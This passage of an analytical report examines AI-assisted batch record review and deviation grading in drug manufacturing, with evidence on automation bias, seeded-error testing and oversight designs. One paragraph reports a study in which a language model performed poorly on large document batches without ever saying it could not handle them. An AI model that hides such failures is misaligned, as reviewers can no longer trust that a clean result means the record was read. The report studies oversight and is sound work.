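Data on whether reviewers agree about the severity of a deviation are equally scarce. GMP Publishing's *Criticality classifications of deviations* states that fixed definitions prevent differences between individual quality staff and between Qualified Persons, but gives no figures. This claim is too optimistic because two people can accept the same definition of "major" and still disagree about whether damp granules are likely to harm anyone. By contrast, Coyne (2026) says in *Applying AI/ML to Deviation Trend Analysis*, a presentation from the drug maker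 Eli Lilly, that different reviewers may identify different trends in the same deviations, but also gives no figures.

A firm could measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the cases on which two people would agree by chance:

**κ = (*a* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*)**

Here *a* is the share of cases on which they agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers each grade 90% of deviations minor and 10% major. If they assigned those grades at random, they would agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

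Without such figures, nobody can say whether a classifier that differs from a reviewer on one deviation in ten does worse than a second reviewer would. A firm that needs a performance baseline to meet draft Annex 22 can't take one from the literature and will have to measure its own staff's performance.

### Tests of AI on GMP records

The closest published equivalent to a test of Bhandari's tool is a study of WinAI, software for auditing factories that make tablets and capsules. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Quality Audits of Oral Solid Dosage Manufacturing Facilities*, Narayanan, Dhanabal and colleagues (2026) tested how well WinAI grades audit findings from 1 (low) to 5 (critical). The software interprets the auditor's comments with a language-processing component, then assigns the grade using written rules. For example, missing in-process data in a batch record is graded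 3, and falsified data is graded 5.

The researchers used 266 findings, of which 254 were simulated and 12 came from live audits. Two trained auditors graded each finding independently and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The agreed grade became the reference standard. The paper doesn't report how often the auditors initially disagreed, which would have been valuable evidence of how consistently people grade findings.

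Narayanan and colleagues report that WinAI was 95.3% accurate on the findings they held back for testing, which were 15% of the total, or about 40. In their table of predicted and actual grades, WinAI graded 81 of 92 findings correctly, or 88%. The paper describes the table's values as "representative", but 92 matches the size of neither the test set nor the full set. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.87 between WinAI and the auditors. With the table's mix of grades, that corresponds to agreement on about 90% of findings, so 95.3% is probably too high.

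All 11 errors in the table were one level away from the correct grade, six too low and five too high. WinAI gave one of the nine critical findings a 4, so its sensitivity for them was 89%. With only nine examples, the true figure could be from about 52% to nearly 100%. The system calls for human review when its language component predicts a high-risk grade or has a confidence score below 0.65. Like the triggers that Rombach and colleagues proposed, these criteria would miss a serious finding that the system graded too low with a high confidence score.

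Inspectors who used WinAI agreed well with one another (kappa 0.84). Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the software makes grading more consistent, but they don't report a kappa for inspectors working without it. Inspectors can also agree because they all accept the software's suggestion, and for that reason the approvers at Bhandari's packaging site would also have shown very high agreement.

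Overall accuracy is a poor guide when serious cases are rare. *Real-Time, Risk-Based Clinical Trial Quality Management in China* describes a similar classifier for problems in clinical trials, built from 1,380 quality reports. Only 2.29% of the findings in those reports were critical. A program that never graded a finding as critical would be right about that grade 97.7% of the time, but would miss every critical finding. At that rate, a firm would need about 1,270 findings to collect the 29 critical examples that the earlier sample-size calculation requires.

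Published tests on batch records cover transcription more than error detection. Agarwal and colleagues' system reproduced the individual steps in three records of 15, 44 and 66 pages with 75 to 83% accuracy. It read about 85% of handwritten entries correctly, so at that rate it would misread about 30 entries in a record with 200.

The causes of the errors are more informative than the percentages:

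- Inspectors had written comments over printed text, and the system could not always separate the two.
- Sites used abbreviations that the system didn't know.
- Some tables ran over several pages, and values ended up in the wrong column.

Of these errors, a value that moves into the wrong column is the most worrying for review by exception. A drying time of 58 minutes looks like a normal temperature in the temperature column, and a rule that checks the range will pass it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge automation bias and want qualified staff to review all the output, but they didn't test whether staff would find the errors. Checking 200 handwritten entries against the paper record would also use up much of the time saved.

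Outside drug manufacturing, *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested whether a language model could find errors that researchers had planted in documents. The model performed tolerably with one to ten documents at a time but very poorly with 48, and it never reported that it couldn't handle the larger batches. It had to fetch each document from a web address, so it may have failed to open some of them, and the results don't show whether this or overload caused the poor performance. In either case, a reviewer who sees only exceptions couldn't distinguish a record that the model never properly read from a clean one. The surrounding software would have to confirm independently that the model had received and processed every page.

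False alarms in that study are hard to interpret. In one trial with a single document, the model reported six errors, none of which the researchers had planted. Some could have been real mistakes in the original, but no expert checked. A firm that tests review software on its own old records will have the same problem, because the first reviewers may have missed errors that the software finds.

Eli Lilly's project, which Coyne presented, looks for patterns across records. Software converts the title and description of each deviation into numbers that represent their meaning, then groups similar deviations. A language model names the groups, and staff decide whether any of them is a trend that needs action. Staff confirmed that the groups matched real trends, but this didn't test whether the software missed any. Coyne gives no performance figures. The method deliberately ignores the categories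 that people assigned, so it wouldn't by itself reveal a site whose ratings were all too low, and a simple count of ratings by site would be better for that purpose.

### Review failures without AI

FDA inspectors were finding poor batch review long before firms had AI. *Batch Record Review as GMP Deviation cited in FDA Warning Letters* (Schmitt, around 2011) reported that production record review was the most frequent subject of FDA's GMP observations. Most of these observations concerned how firms handled deviations and corrective actions, not how they read the record. But one firm used a form of review by exception without software, in which the responsible official reviewed batch records only when staff noticed a problem with the finished product.

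A reviewer can also find an error and deal with it badly. ECA Foundation's *FDA Warning Letter for inadequate Batch Record Review* describes a Chinese maker of active ingredients whose batch records had blank entries and missing signatures. Quality assurance had put sticky notes on some of the records telling operators to enter data. The reviewers had evidently noticed the gaps, but an entry made because of a sticky note is poor evidence of what happened during production. An electronic record that timestamps each entry would make late additions easier to see.

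Three more recent cases show review failing at different points. In the first, FDA's *Private Label Skin Care, Inc* (2025), the firm's contract manufacturer warned it of elevated impurities in one of its skin products, but the firm kept distributing the affected batches. It announced a recall only after FDA recommended in August 2025 that it consider removing them from the market. Even then, its quality unit had not determined whether other batches, or other products with the same ingredient, had the same problem.

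*FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations*, a trade report from RAPS, describes two warning letters from 2026. One firm, a sterile drug manufacturer, had received more than 90 complaints about containers and closed many of the investigations without finding a root cause. A recall of epinephrine, an emergency drug for severe allergic reactions, followed on 1 April 2026. The other firm, Spa De Soleil, had kept testing until it got passing results. A batch record that contained only the final result would have looked normal to both software and a careful reader.

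The third, FDA's *kdc/one Chatsworth, Inc* (2026), found that a maker of over-the-counter drugs had released batches without adequate laboratory tests against their final specifications, including tests of the identity and strength of each active ingredient. Software is well suited to preventing part of this failure because it can block release until every required result is present, but this only works if the firm's specification requires the right tests.

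Better detection would not have helped much in the first two cases, because the firms had already learned of the problems from the contract manufacturer and from complaints. The earlier formula for review by exception assumes that the firm acts on every defect reviewers recognise. If the software flags 90% of defects, reviewers recognise 90% of those and the firm acts properly on 90% of what they recognise, the firm deals with only 73% of defects (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A vendor can improve the flagging rate, but how often the firm acts properly depends on management.

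Better-known firms have had these failures too. FDA's *CareFusion 213 LLC* (2026), a letter to a maker of sterile drugs, and *Jabil Inc* (2026), a letter to a contract manufacturer, both list failure to investigate discrepancies thoroughly as the first violation. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA cites drug firms for CGMP violations, failing to provide records*, reports that FDA also faulted the quality unit at Genzyme Ireland, which makes a treatment for haemophilia.

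Warning letters are reliable evidence that a particular failure occurred, and they often describe it in useful detail. Like accident reports, they can't provide a failure rate, because they leave out the records that the same reviewers handled correctly. Citation counts can't provide one either, because inspectors find more of whatever they look for and the citation categories are inconsistent. Schmitt found complaints about unreviewed batch records under three different sections of the regulations, including one on building design.

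The letters weaken the assumption that full human review is a dependable standard for judging software, but they don't show that software would have done better at the same firms. A quality unit that closes complaints without finding a cause could close exceptions the same way, and the Purolea case suggests that a firm with weak controls may use AI without checking its output.

### How many firms use AI

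Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many drug makers use AI to review batch records. The closest figure comes from an audience poll during one of Pharmaceutical Online's online discussions. Anderson reported the results in August 2026 in *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation*. Sixteen percent of respondents said their organisation used AI or automation in GMP documentation with formal governance and human review. Another 28% were running limited pilots, 28% were exploring uses, and nearly a quarter were not considering AI.

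Anderson doesn't report how many people responded. If 50 did, the 16% would be eight people, and the margin of error alone would put the true share between about 8 and 29%. People who attend a discussion of digital documentation are probably also more interested in it than the rest of the industry. The question covered "AI or automation", so a firm with ordinary written rules could have answered yes.

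Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues (2025) put the share of companies piloting or deploying AI higher, at 35%, in a review called *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. This figure refers to ongoing process verification, in which firms monitor whether a manufacturing process stays under control from batch to batch. Reviewing a record for release is a different task. The researchers took the figure from secondary reports, including one in Forbes, and give no sample.

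Regulators' records don't establish whether drug manufacturers use AI to review batch records or classify deviations. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists AI uses that companies and other applicants have discussed with the agency. The manufacturing entries include visual inspection, shelf-life prediction and computer models of production processes, but none names batch record review or deviation classification. One entry refers only to support for "manufacturing and supply processes", which could include either. The agency states that the list is not comprehensive, and a firm might install such software without discussing it with the agency first.

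### Why faster release is not better detection

Company figures mostly measure speed or the number of operator mistakes. Rockwell Automation's *Pharma quality assurance*, for example, claims that electronic batch records reduce documentation and procedural errors by 50 to 80%, but doesn't explain how the company got those numbers. Such a reduction would be valuable, because it is better for a barcode scan to stop an operator from adding the wrong ingredient than for a reviewer to discover the mistake a week later. But it wouldn't show that reviewers catch a larger share of the remaining errors. They may catch a smaller share, because those errors are rarer and include the ones that automatic checks couldn't prevent.

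Release can get faster when detection gets worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 batches, reviewers who recognised 90% of flagged defects found 16.2 defective batches, and those who recognised 70% found 12.6. Suppose each defective batch they find is delayed by 20 days while staff investigate. Averaged over all 1,000 batches, the delay is 7.8 hours with the better reviewers and 6.0 hours with the worse ones. A plant with the worse reviewers would therefore report faster release, but 3.6 more defective batches would reach the market.

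A fall in release time from four weeks to six hours, like the one at Cook's plant, is far too large for missed defects to explain. Most of it must come from less waiting and less routine reading. Some of the causes should help detection, such as asking operators about an exception while they still remember the shift. So a firm can't tell from a shorter release time whether detection got better, got worse or stayed the same, and has to count errors to find out.

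Narayanan and colleagues used a better design than the vendors, because auditors did the same audits both manually and with WinAI. The average time fell from 127 minutes to 76 with WinAI. They could also have counted how many problems each method found, but the paper reports no such comparison. A firm introducing review by exception could run both methods on the same batches for a few months and record the defects each one finds. It could then add any defects that surfaced later through complaints, stability tests or recalls, as the researchers in the Swedish screening trial added cancers that appeared between screenings. The count would still miss errors that neither method found and that never caused a noticeable problem.

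## Tests of ways to keep review effective

A firm that runs full reading and review by exception side by side for a few months learns how well each works at the start. Staff, software and products then change, so the firm also needs ways to keep review effective and to notice when it isn't. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of these methods on batch records. The closest evidence comes from airport baggage screening, laboratory search experiments and medical diagnosis, and it is stronger on measuring reviewers' performance than on making them more careful.

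### Reading a random sample of unflagged records

Reviewers can look for errors that raise no exception by reading some of the unflagged records in full. Software picks these records at random so that nobody can predict which ones will be read, and a reviewer reads each as if there had been no automatic check.

In the example of 1,000 batches, 884 records are unflagged and 2 of those are defective. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the two, the firm must read about 686 unflagged records. That leaves 198 unread, and the probability that both defective records are among them is (198 ÷ 884) × (197 ÷ 883), or about 5%. At three hours each, reading the 686 would take about 2,060 hours. With the 116 flagged records, people would read 80% of all records, which defeats the purpose of review by exception. The calculation assumes that readers notice every defect. If they notice 80%,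 they must read about 858 of the 884 for the same chance of finding at least one.

A sample of 50 records takes less time to read, at 150 hours, but has only an 11% chance of including a defective one. If readers find nothing in it, the firm can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 50 of the 884 are defective. The sample is much better at revealing a large failure. If someone switched off a rule and 60 defective records went unflagged, it would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. Random reading at this scale is therefore worth doing as a check for broken rules.

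Firms can learn more from the sample if they record when each defect was found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns companies that use AI to develop AI, proposes tracking randomly selected outputs. The company would record whether a person reviewed the output, how serious any defect was, and whether someone found it during review, after review or only once the output was in use. For batches, the last category would be defects found after release.

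### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

Measuring reviewers with seeded errors takes less time because the plant doesn't have to wait for real defects. To collect 29 naturally defective records from the unflagged ones, it would have to read about 12,800 records, which would take about 38,000 hours. If it instead hid 29 seeded errors among 261 sound records, the review would take 870 hours. However, seeding one record in ten makes errors far more common than usual, so the prevalence effect would probably make reviewers look better than they are.

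A seeded error measures different things depending on where the firm puts it. An error in the data that the software checks measures the software's sensitivity, *s*. One in the exception queue measures *f*, the share of flagged defects that reviewers recognise, and one in a record that someone reads in full measures *u*, the share of unflagged defects that readers find.

Airports have done this for years with threat image projection (TIP), which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projected image, so that it can't distract from a real weapon.

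Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. When screeners missed more than a tenth of the images, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, experts recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

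They then compared the scores with covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener's odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in TIP score. Earlier evidence was mixed, with a modest correlation in one data set and none in another. Screeners did better on projected images than in the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items. A firm should likewise use its reviewers' scores on seeded errors to compare teams or periods, and assume that reviewers find a smaller share of real errors.

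A drug plant has far fewer items to seed than an airport. The airport's screeners each saw an average of 345 projected threats every six months. In the example of 1,000 batches, seeding the 116-record exception queue at the airport's rate of 2.9% would give about three seeded errors for the whole team. Even seeding one record in ten would give only about a dozen. Most plants could therefore measure a team over a year or more, but could not fairly rank its members.

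### Do seeded errors make people more careful?

Airports also use TIP in the hope that screeners who see threats more often will miss fewer of them. Many other remedies for the prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, splitting the image in two, and making them wait before they could answer. The failure of forced waiting suggests that setting a minimum reading time for each record may not work either. Having two people search has helped in some studies but not in others.

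Becker and colleagues had better results with "probes", extra images that contain a known target. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and found more of the rare targets when the researchers mixed in probes. In the third experiment, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, students looked for two different letters, but all the probes contained the same one. They improved only on that letter. A firm that seeds records only with missing signatures should therefore expect no improvement in how well reviewers spot a limit taken from the wrong document.

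Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether a single reader who also sees many known targets could outperform two independent readers with the same total workload. The added images raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with more realistic images, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. They had become readier to say "yes", with no convincing gain in their ability to tell targets from other items. Chen and Howe also describe experiments in which professional screeners and cell specialists did improve in this ability after a short burst of frequent targets, but such effects fade within a few dozen searches.

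These experiments used very high rates of known targets. Becker and colleagues added one probe for every five ordinary images. A plant that seeded its records at that rate would spend a sixth of its reviewers' time on fictitious batches. There is much stronger evidence that seeding measures how well reviewers catch errors than that it helps them catch more, so a firm should choose the rate it needs for measurement.

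### Realistic errors that stay out of the batch record

If seeded errors look artificial, reviewers may catch them by recognising the test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 professional screeners 600 projected threats. About one image in six looked wrong, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, and screeners missed those threats less often, by about 6.5 percentage points. Because most images looked realistic, correcting the flaws would have raised the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Scores at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, possibly because screeners had come to recognise the images, and by the end the scores were much less useful for distinguishing between screeners.

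Seeded errors can easily be too obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, and the models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. Making the errors harder to find required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. A firm could similarly remove the entry showing that someone cleaned the dryer from a batch record, or cut the remark about sticking powder from a deviation report and leave the rest intact. The best source of ideas is the errors that the firm's own reviewers have missed.

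Tests that plant errors in records should also include some records without errors, because otherwise a reviewer who queries everything would score perfectly. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on four versions of each paper, one clean and three with four errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant. The clean version was used to measure false alarms, and spreading the errors over three versions kept them from being unnaturally dense.

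A false entry in a live batch record would be a serious GMP violation in itself, and staff might reject or release medicine because of it. Firms can avoid this if they keep the test material separate:

- Staff make a copy of an old record, change its batch number and plant the error in the copy. The original stays untouched.
- The copy sits in a test system that looks the same to reviewers but has no connection to stock or release. Its batch number is one that the live system would refuse.
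- Someone outside the review team keeps a list of every seeded error and its location, and a colleague confirms that each is really there.
- The system reveals the error as soon as the reviewer decides, before anyone holds a batch, calls a supplier or notifies a regulator.
- The result goes into a training or performance file.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) illustrates why a list of the planted errors matters. The researchers built 120 sets of financial audit documents, planted one error in each of 100 sets, and recorded every error in a separate file. The sets with errors were statistically indistinguishable from the clean ones, and the researchers could show this only because they knew where the errors were.

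Reviewers, like airport screeners, should know that they will be tested with seeded errors, but not when. Keeping the seeding secret would damage trust, and reviewers would soon find out anyway. A reviewer who has found the seeded error in a session may relax, just as a screener may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contained no projected threat. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep their covert tests. A plant has no direct equivalent, though an occasional independent rereading of live records comes close.

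### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Reviewers who see a model's grade first tend to use it as their starting point. The obvious remedy is to have them read the evidence and enter their own grade before the software shows the model's. Psychologists call this kind of intervention cognitive forcing because it interrupts the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca et al. (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people. Participants had to identify the ingredient in a meal with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions significantly more than simple explanations did. They most helped people who enjoy thinking hard, but did not eliminate over-reliance in any group.

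In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment before or after making their own judgment. In the first of two experiments, 150 people judged three defendants from witness statements. What appeared to be an AI system assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third wrongly. The wrong assessment reduced participants' accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgment.

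The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, software that assesses how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see its assessment first, then confirm or modify it. They reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. Many deviation tools use the same "confirm or modify" screen, which never requires reviewers to form their own opinion.

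But committing first doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), forcing made people rely less on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones, and left them no better off overall than people without AI.

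In a randomised trial with 70 physicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether physicians should see a language model's opinion before or after giving their own. The model was usually right. Physicians who saw its opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources (75%). On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's opinion first did better by 8.9 percentage points. The order therefore seems to matter most when the model is wrong, and giving their own opinion first may make physicians less accurate when it is right.

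Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer still influenced it. A firm could easily reproduce this problem by giving a deviation classifier the reviewer's grade along with the report. The classifier's agreement would then be weak evidence that the grade was right. The software should run the model before the reviewer enters a grade and hide the result until then.

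Answering first took physicians a modest 57 seconds longer per case in that trial, or 92 seconds once the researchers excluded those who had not followed the instructions. But both groups had to read the case anyway. A reviewer who currently approves grades from a summary would have to start reading the evidence, which takes much longer. People may also resent having to answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating.

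### Explanations, highlighted evidence and warnings

Vendors often suggest that software explain its answer or highlight the relevant part of the record. This would help a reviewer who accepts wrong grades because she can't see where they came from. But AI Watchdog cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. A fluent reason for grading a deviation "minor" may be more persuasive than the grade alone.

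In five studies with 731 participants, also summarised in AI Watchdog, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer with the explanation took less effort than doing the task alone. For batch review, this suggests that a link that opens the drying chart at the right minute would help more than a paragraph explaining why the temperature was acceptable. The reviewer can check the chart in seconds but could test the paragraph only by redoing the investigation.

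A reviewer who looks only at the highlighted sentence will miss an omission elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026), a medical review, cautions that a plausible heatmap (an image coloured to show what influenced a model) does not prove how the model reached its answer or prevent over-reliance.

Such tools may be more useful to the people who test a model than to those who review its output. Draft Annex 22 would require firms to record which features contributed to a model's decisions during testing, and to check that those features are relevant. At Bhandari's packaging site, a list of the words that raised the model's grades would have included many terms from sterile production. A tester could have seen from that list that the model was unsuitable before it graded any deviations there.

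Warnings cost almost nothing but do little while people are using the software. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified images by their share of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. People without AI misclassified 4% of those images. People with AI misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had been told that the AI could make mistakes. The warning had a larger effect in a later phase without the AI, when people who had received it misclassified 15% and the others 24%. It may have kept some people from learning the AI's mistake. A firm should still tell reviewers about a model's known faults, but shouldn't count this as a control.

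### Sending "undecided" cases to a person

Draft Annex 22 suggests that a model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. The software can then send the deviation to an experienced reviewer without a suggested grade. This deals with errors that show up as low confidence, and keeps expert time for the cases that need it.

The value of sending low-confidence classifications to a person depends on whether low confidence goes with wrong answers, which the firm can check on past deviations. Suppose a classifier grades 1,000 old deviations and gets 60 wrong. If the 100 with the lowest confidence include 40 of the 60 errors, sending those 100 to a person is clearly worthwhile. If they include only six, as they would on average if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, picking 100 at random would work just as well. Even in the first case, the other 20 errors would still go through.

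A model should also return "undecided" for any input outside its intended use, even if its confidence is high. The thyroid review recommends explicit abstention in such cases.

The person who receives the case must also be able to do better than the model. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026), a study of eye images, points out that arbitration between an AI and human readers corrects the AI's errors only if the readers don't make the same ones. An expert who has only the incomplete incident description the model had may do no better, so she needs the batch record and a way to reach the operator. EMA's questions for its 2026 workshop included how to ensure "timely escalation" when a safeguard fails or detects uncertainty. Firms will need their own answer, because an undecided deviation can sit in a queue while the batch ships.

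### Limits on false alarms and workload

A firm can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an exception, at the risk of missing some real defects. In the example of 1,000 batches, the software flags 18 defective records and 98 sound ones. Suppose a higher threshold halves the false alarms to 49 but lowers sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.85, so the software flags 17 defective records. Reviewers who recognised 70% of flagged defects before must now recognise at least 74% for the plant to find as many as it did. That seems achievable with a queue of 66 records instead of 116. Reviewers who already recognised 90% would have to reach 95%, which is much less likely. The firm therefore needs to know *f*, the share of flagged defects its reviewers recognise, before it can tell whether fewer alarms would help.

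Airport screening provides some direct evidence on workload. Screeners at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed position about every 20 minutes. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss airport security research centre CASRA, describes a study of TIP data in which screeners' performance fell after only ten minutes when workload was high. Batch reviewers would lose track of a three-hour record if they stopped every ten minutes, but a firm could alternate record review with other work and limit how many exceptions one person closes in a day.

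These limits are a matter of judgment because nobody has established a safe number of exceptions. How the firm responds when the queue exceeds the limit matters more than the number. If it hides low-severity exceptions, it has lowered the software's sensitivity without testing the effect. It should hold the batches or bring in more reviewers, and accept that release will take longer.

### Trend review across sites and batches

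Some errors, such as those caused by a slowly drifting probe, show up only when someone compares many records, and software can do most of the comparison. For each site, product type and model version, it can plot yields and readings over time and count how many deviations received each grade. A quality specialist then investigates anything unusual.

The main evidence for this remedy is the single case that Bhandari reported, but the reasoning behind it is sound.

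Frequent comparisons produce false signals. If a firm makes 20 independent comparisons a month and investigates any result that would occur by chance one time in 20, it has a 64% chance of at least one false signal each month (1 − 0.95²⁰). Requiring stronger evidence before investigating would reduce false signals but delay the detection of real problems. Trend review is slow in any case, and some of the affected batches may already be with patients, so it can't replace review before release.

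### Retesting after a change

A good test result applies only to the model, site and products that the firm tested. Draft Annex 22 would require firms to assess any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and to justify a decision not to retest. The practical way to retest is to keep a set of past deviations with agreed grades, including enough serious ones from each site, and have the model grade them again whenever something changes. If a vendor updates a hosted language model, the firm can compare the new grades with the old ones the same day.

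The input people give a model can change its accuracy as much as an update can. The thyroid review describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients are too few for a precise estimate, but a deviation classifier's accuracy also depends on what operators enter. If operators at one site write three careful paragraphs and those at another write "temp high, adjusted", a test at the first site is weak evidence of accuracy at the second. A new reporting form is therefore also a reason to retest the classifier.

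In Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk* (2026), Arif Azad, an engineering validation director at Pfizer, says he would move from a pilot to routine use only after the firm has defined the data sources, model version, review process, monitoring and a plan for retiring the tool. This is sensible, though he offers it as professional advice, not as a finding. The work mainly takes experts' time, because a new site may have few serious deviations on file and experts have to agree on the right grade for each.

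### Warning signs in reviewers' behaviour

Between tests, a firm can watch how reviewers behave. Brice Dreamer, a consultant at Eliquent Life Sciences, gives two warning signs in an interview with O'Connell, *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape* (November 2026). Reviewers may have stopped checking if their correction rate drops to zero, meaning they no longer change anything the AI produces, or if review time suddenly falls.

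Dreamer adds that both might reflect better performance. A vendor may have fixed the fault that reviewers kept correcting, or a new screen may have saved them from searching through five documents. A run without corrections can also happen by chance. A reviewer who normally corrects one grade in ten will make no corrections in ten cases about 35% of the time. For 30 cases, the probability falls to 4%, so it is reasonable to ask why there were no corrections.

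If reviewers have stopped making corrections, the firm can test them with seeded errors. If they still catch these as often as before, the model has probably improved. If they now miss them, they have probably stopped checking. Without seeded errors, the firm can have an independent person regrade a random sample of the approved cases.

The thyroid review recommends recording the person's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision for every case. The firm can then count how often people changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result, and how often they did the reverse. A correction rate alone can't distinguish the two. It is also easy to manipulate, since a reviewer who knows that her manager watches it can raise it with trivial edits, such as changing a comma.

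Managers should be slow to blame individuals for poor results. Buser and colleagues' figures suggest that judging one person fairly takes a couple of hundred seeded errors, more than most reviewers will see in several years. A sudden fall in review time across a whole team is more likely to come from a new deadline than from many reviewers becoming careless at once.

### A design for a deviation classifier

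Suppose a firm wants a model to help grade deviations at two sites, one sterile and one for packaging. Each site has 600 deviations a year, of which about 30 deserve a high rating. Four reviewers cover both sites. The table shows one possible design.

| Part | How it works | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | At each site, the model must give a high rating to all of 29 past deviations that deserve one. Testers also check its false alarms and which words drove its grades. | Statistics for the sample size, judgment for the rest |
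| Reviewer grades first | The reviewer reads the report and original evidence and enters a grade with a reason. Only then does the software show the model's grade, which the model produced without seeing hers. | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Disagreements | The reviewer may change her grade. If she lowers it, or still disagrees with the model, a second reviewer grades the case without seeing either answer. The higher grade applies in the meantime. | Judgment |
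| "Undecided" cases | An experienced reviewer grades them with no suggestion from the model. | Judgment, after a check that low confidence predicts errors |
| Seeded errors | The team receives five fictitious deviations a month, some of them with a key fact missing. | Good evidence as a measurement, weak evidence that it improves detection |
| Trend review | A specialist compares grades by site, product type and reviewer every month. | One reported case and judgment |
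| Changes | The software hides the model's grades after a change of site, product type, reporting form or model version, until the model passes a new test. | Judgment, in line with the draft EU rules |

The 60 seeded deviations a year would make up about 5% of what reviewers see. If the team graded 54 of them correctly, its true accuracy could be from about 80% to 96%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a collapse in checking, but not a small decline. Each reviewer would see only 15 seeded deviations, which is too few to rank reviewers by their results.

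The design would take more time than approving the model's suggestions. If reading the evidence adds 12 minutes to each deviation, the total is 240 hours a year. Writing and reviewing the seeded cases might take another 80 hours, and second reviews of one deviation in ten another 40. Reviewers would read nearly as much as they would without a model, so the firm would gain a second opinion but shouldn't expect to save much time.

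The firm can test whether seeing the model's answer helps reviewers grade deviations more accurately. After a year, a panel could use the original evidence to grade 200 of the deviations, then compare its grades with those the reviewers gave before and after seeing the model's answer. If the reviewers' first grades were more accurate, the firm should stop showing them the model's answer.
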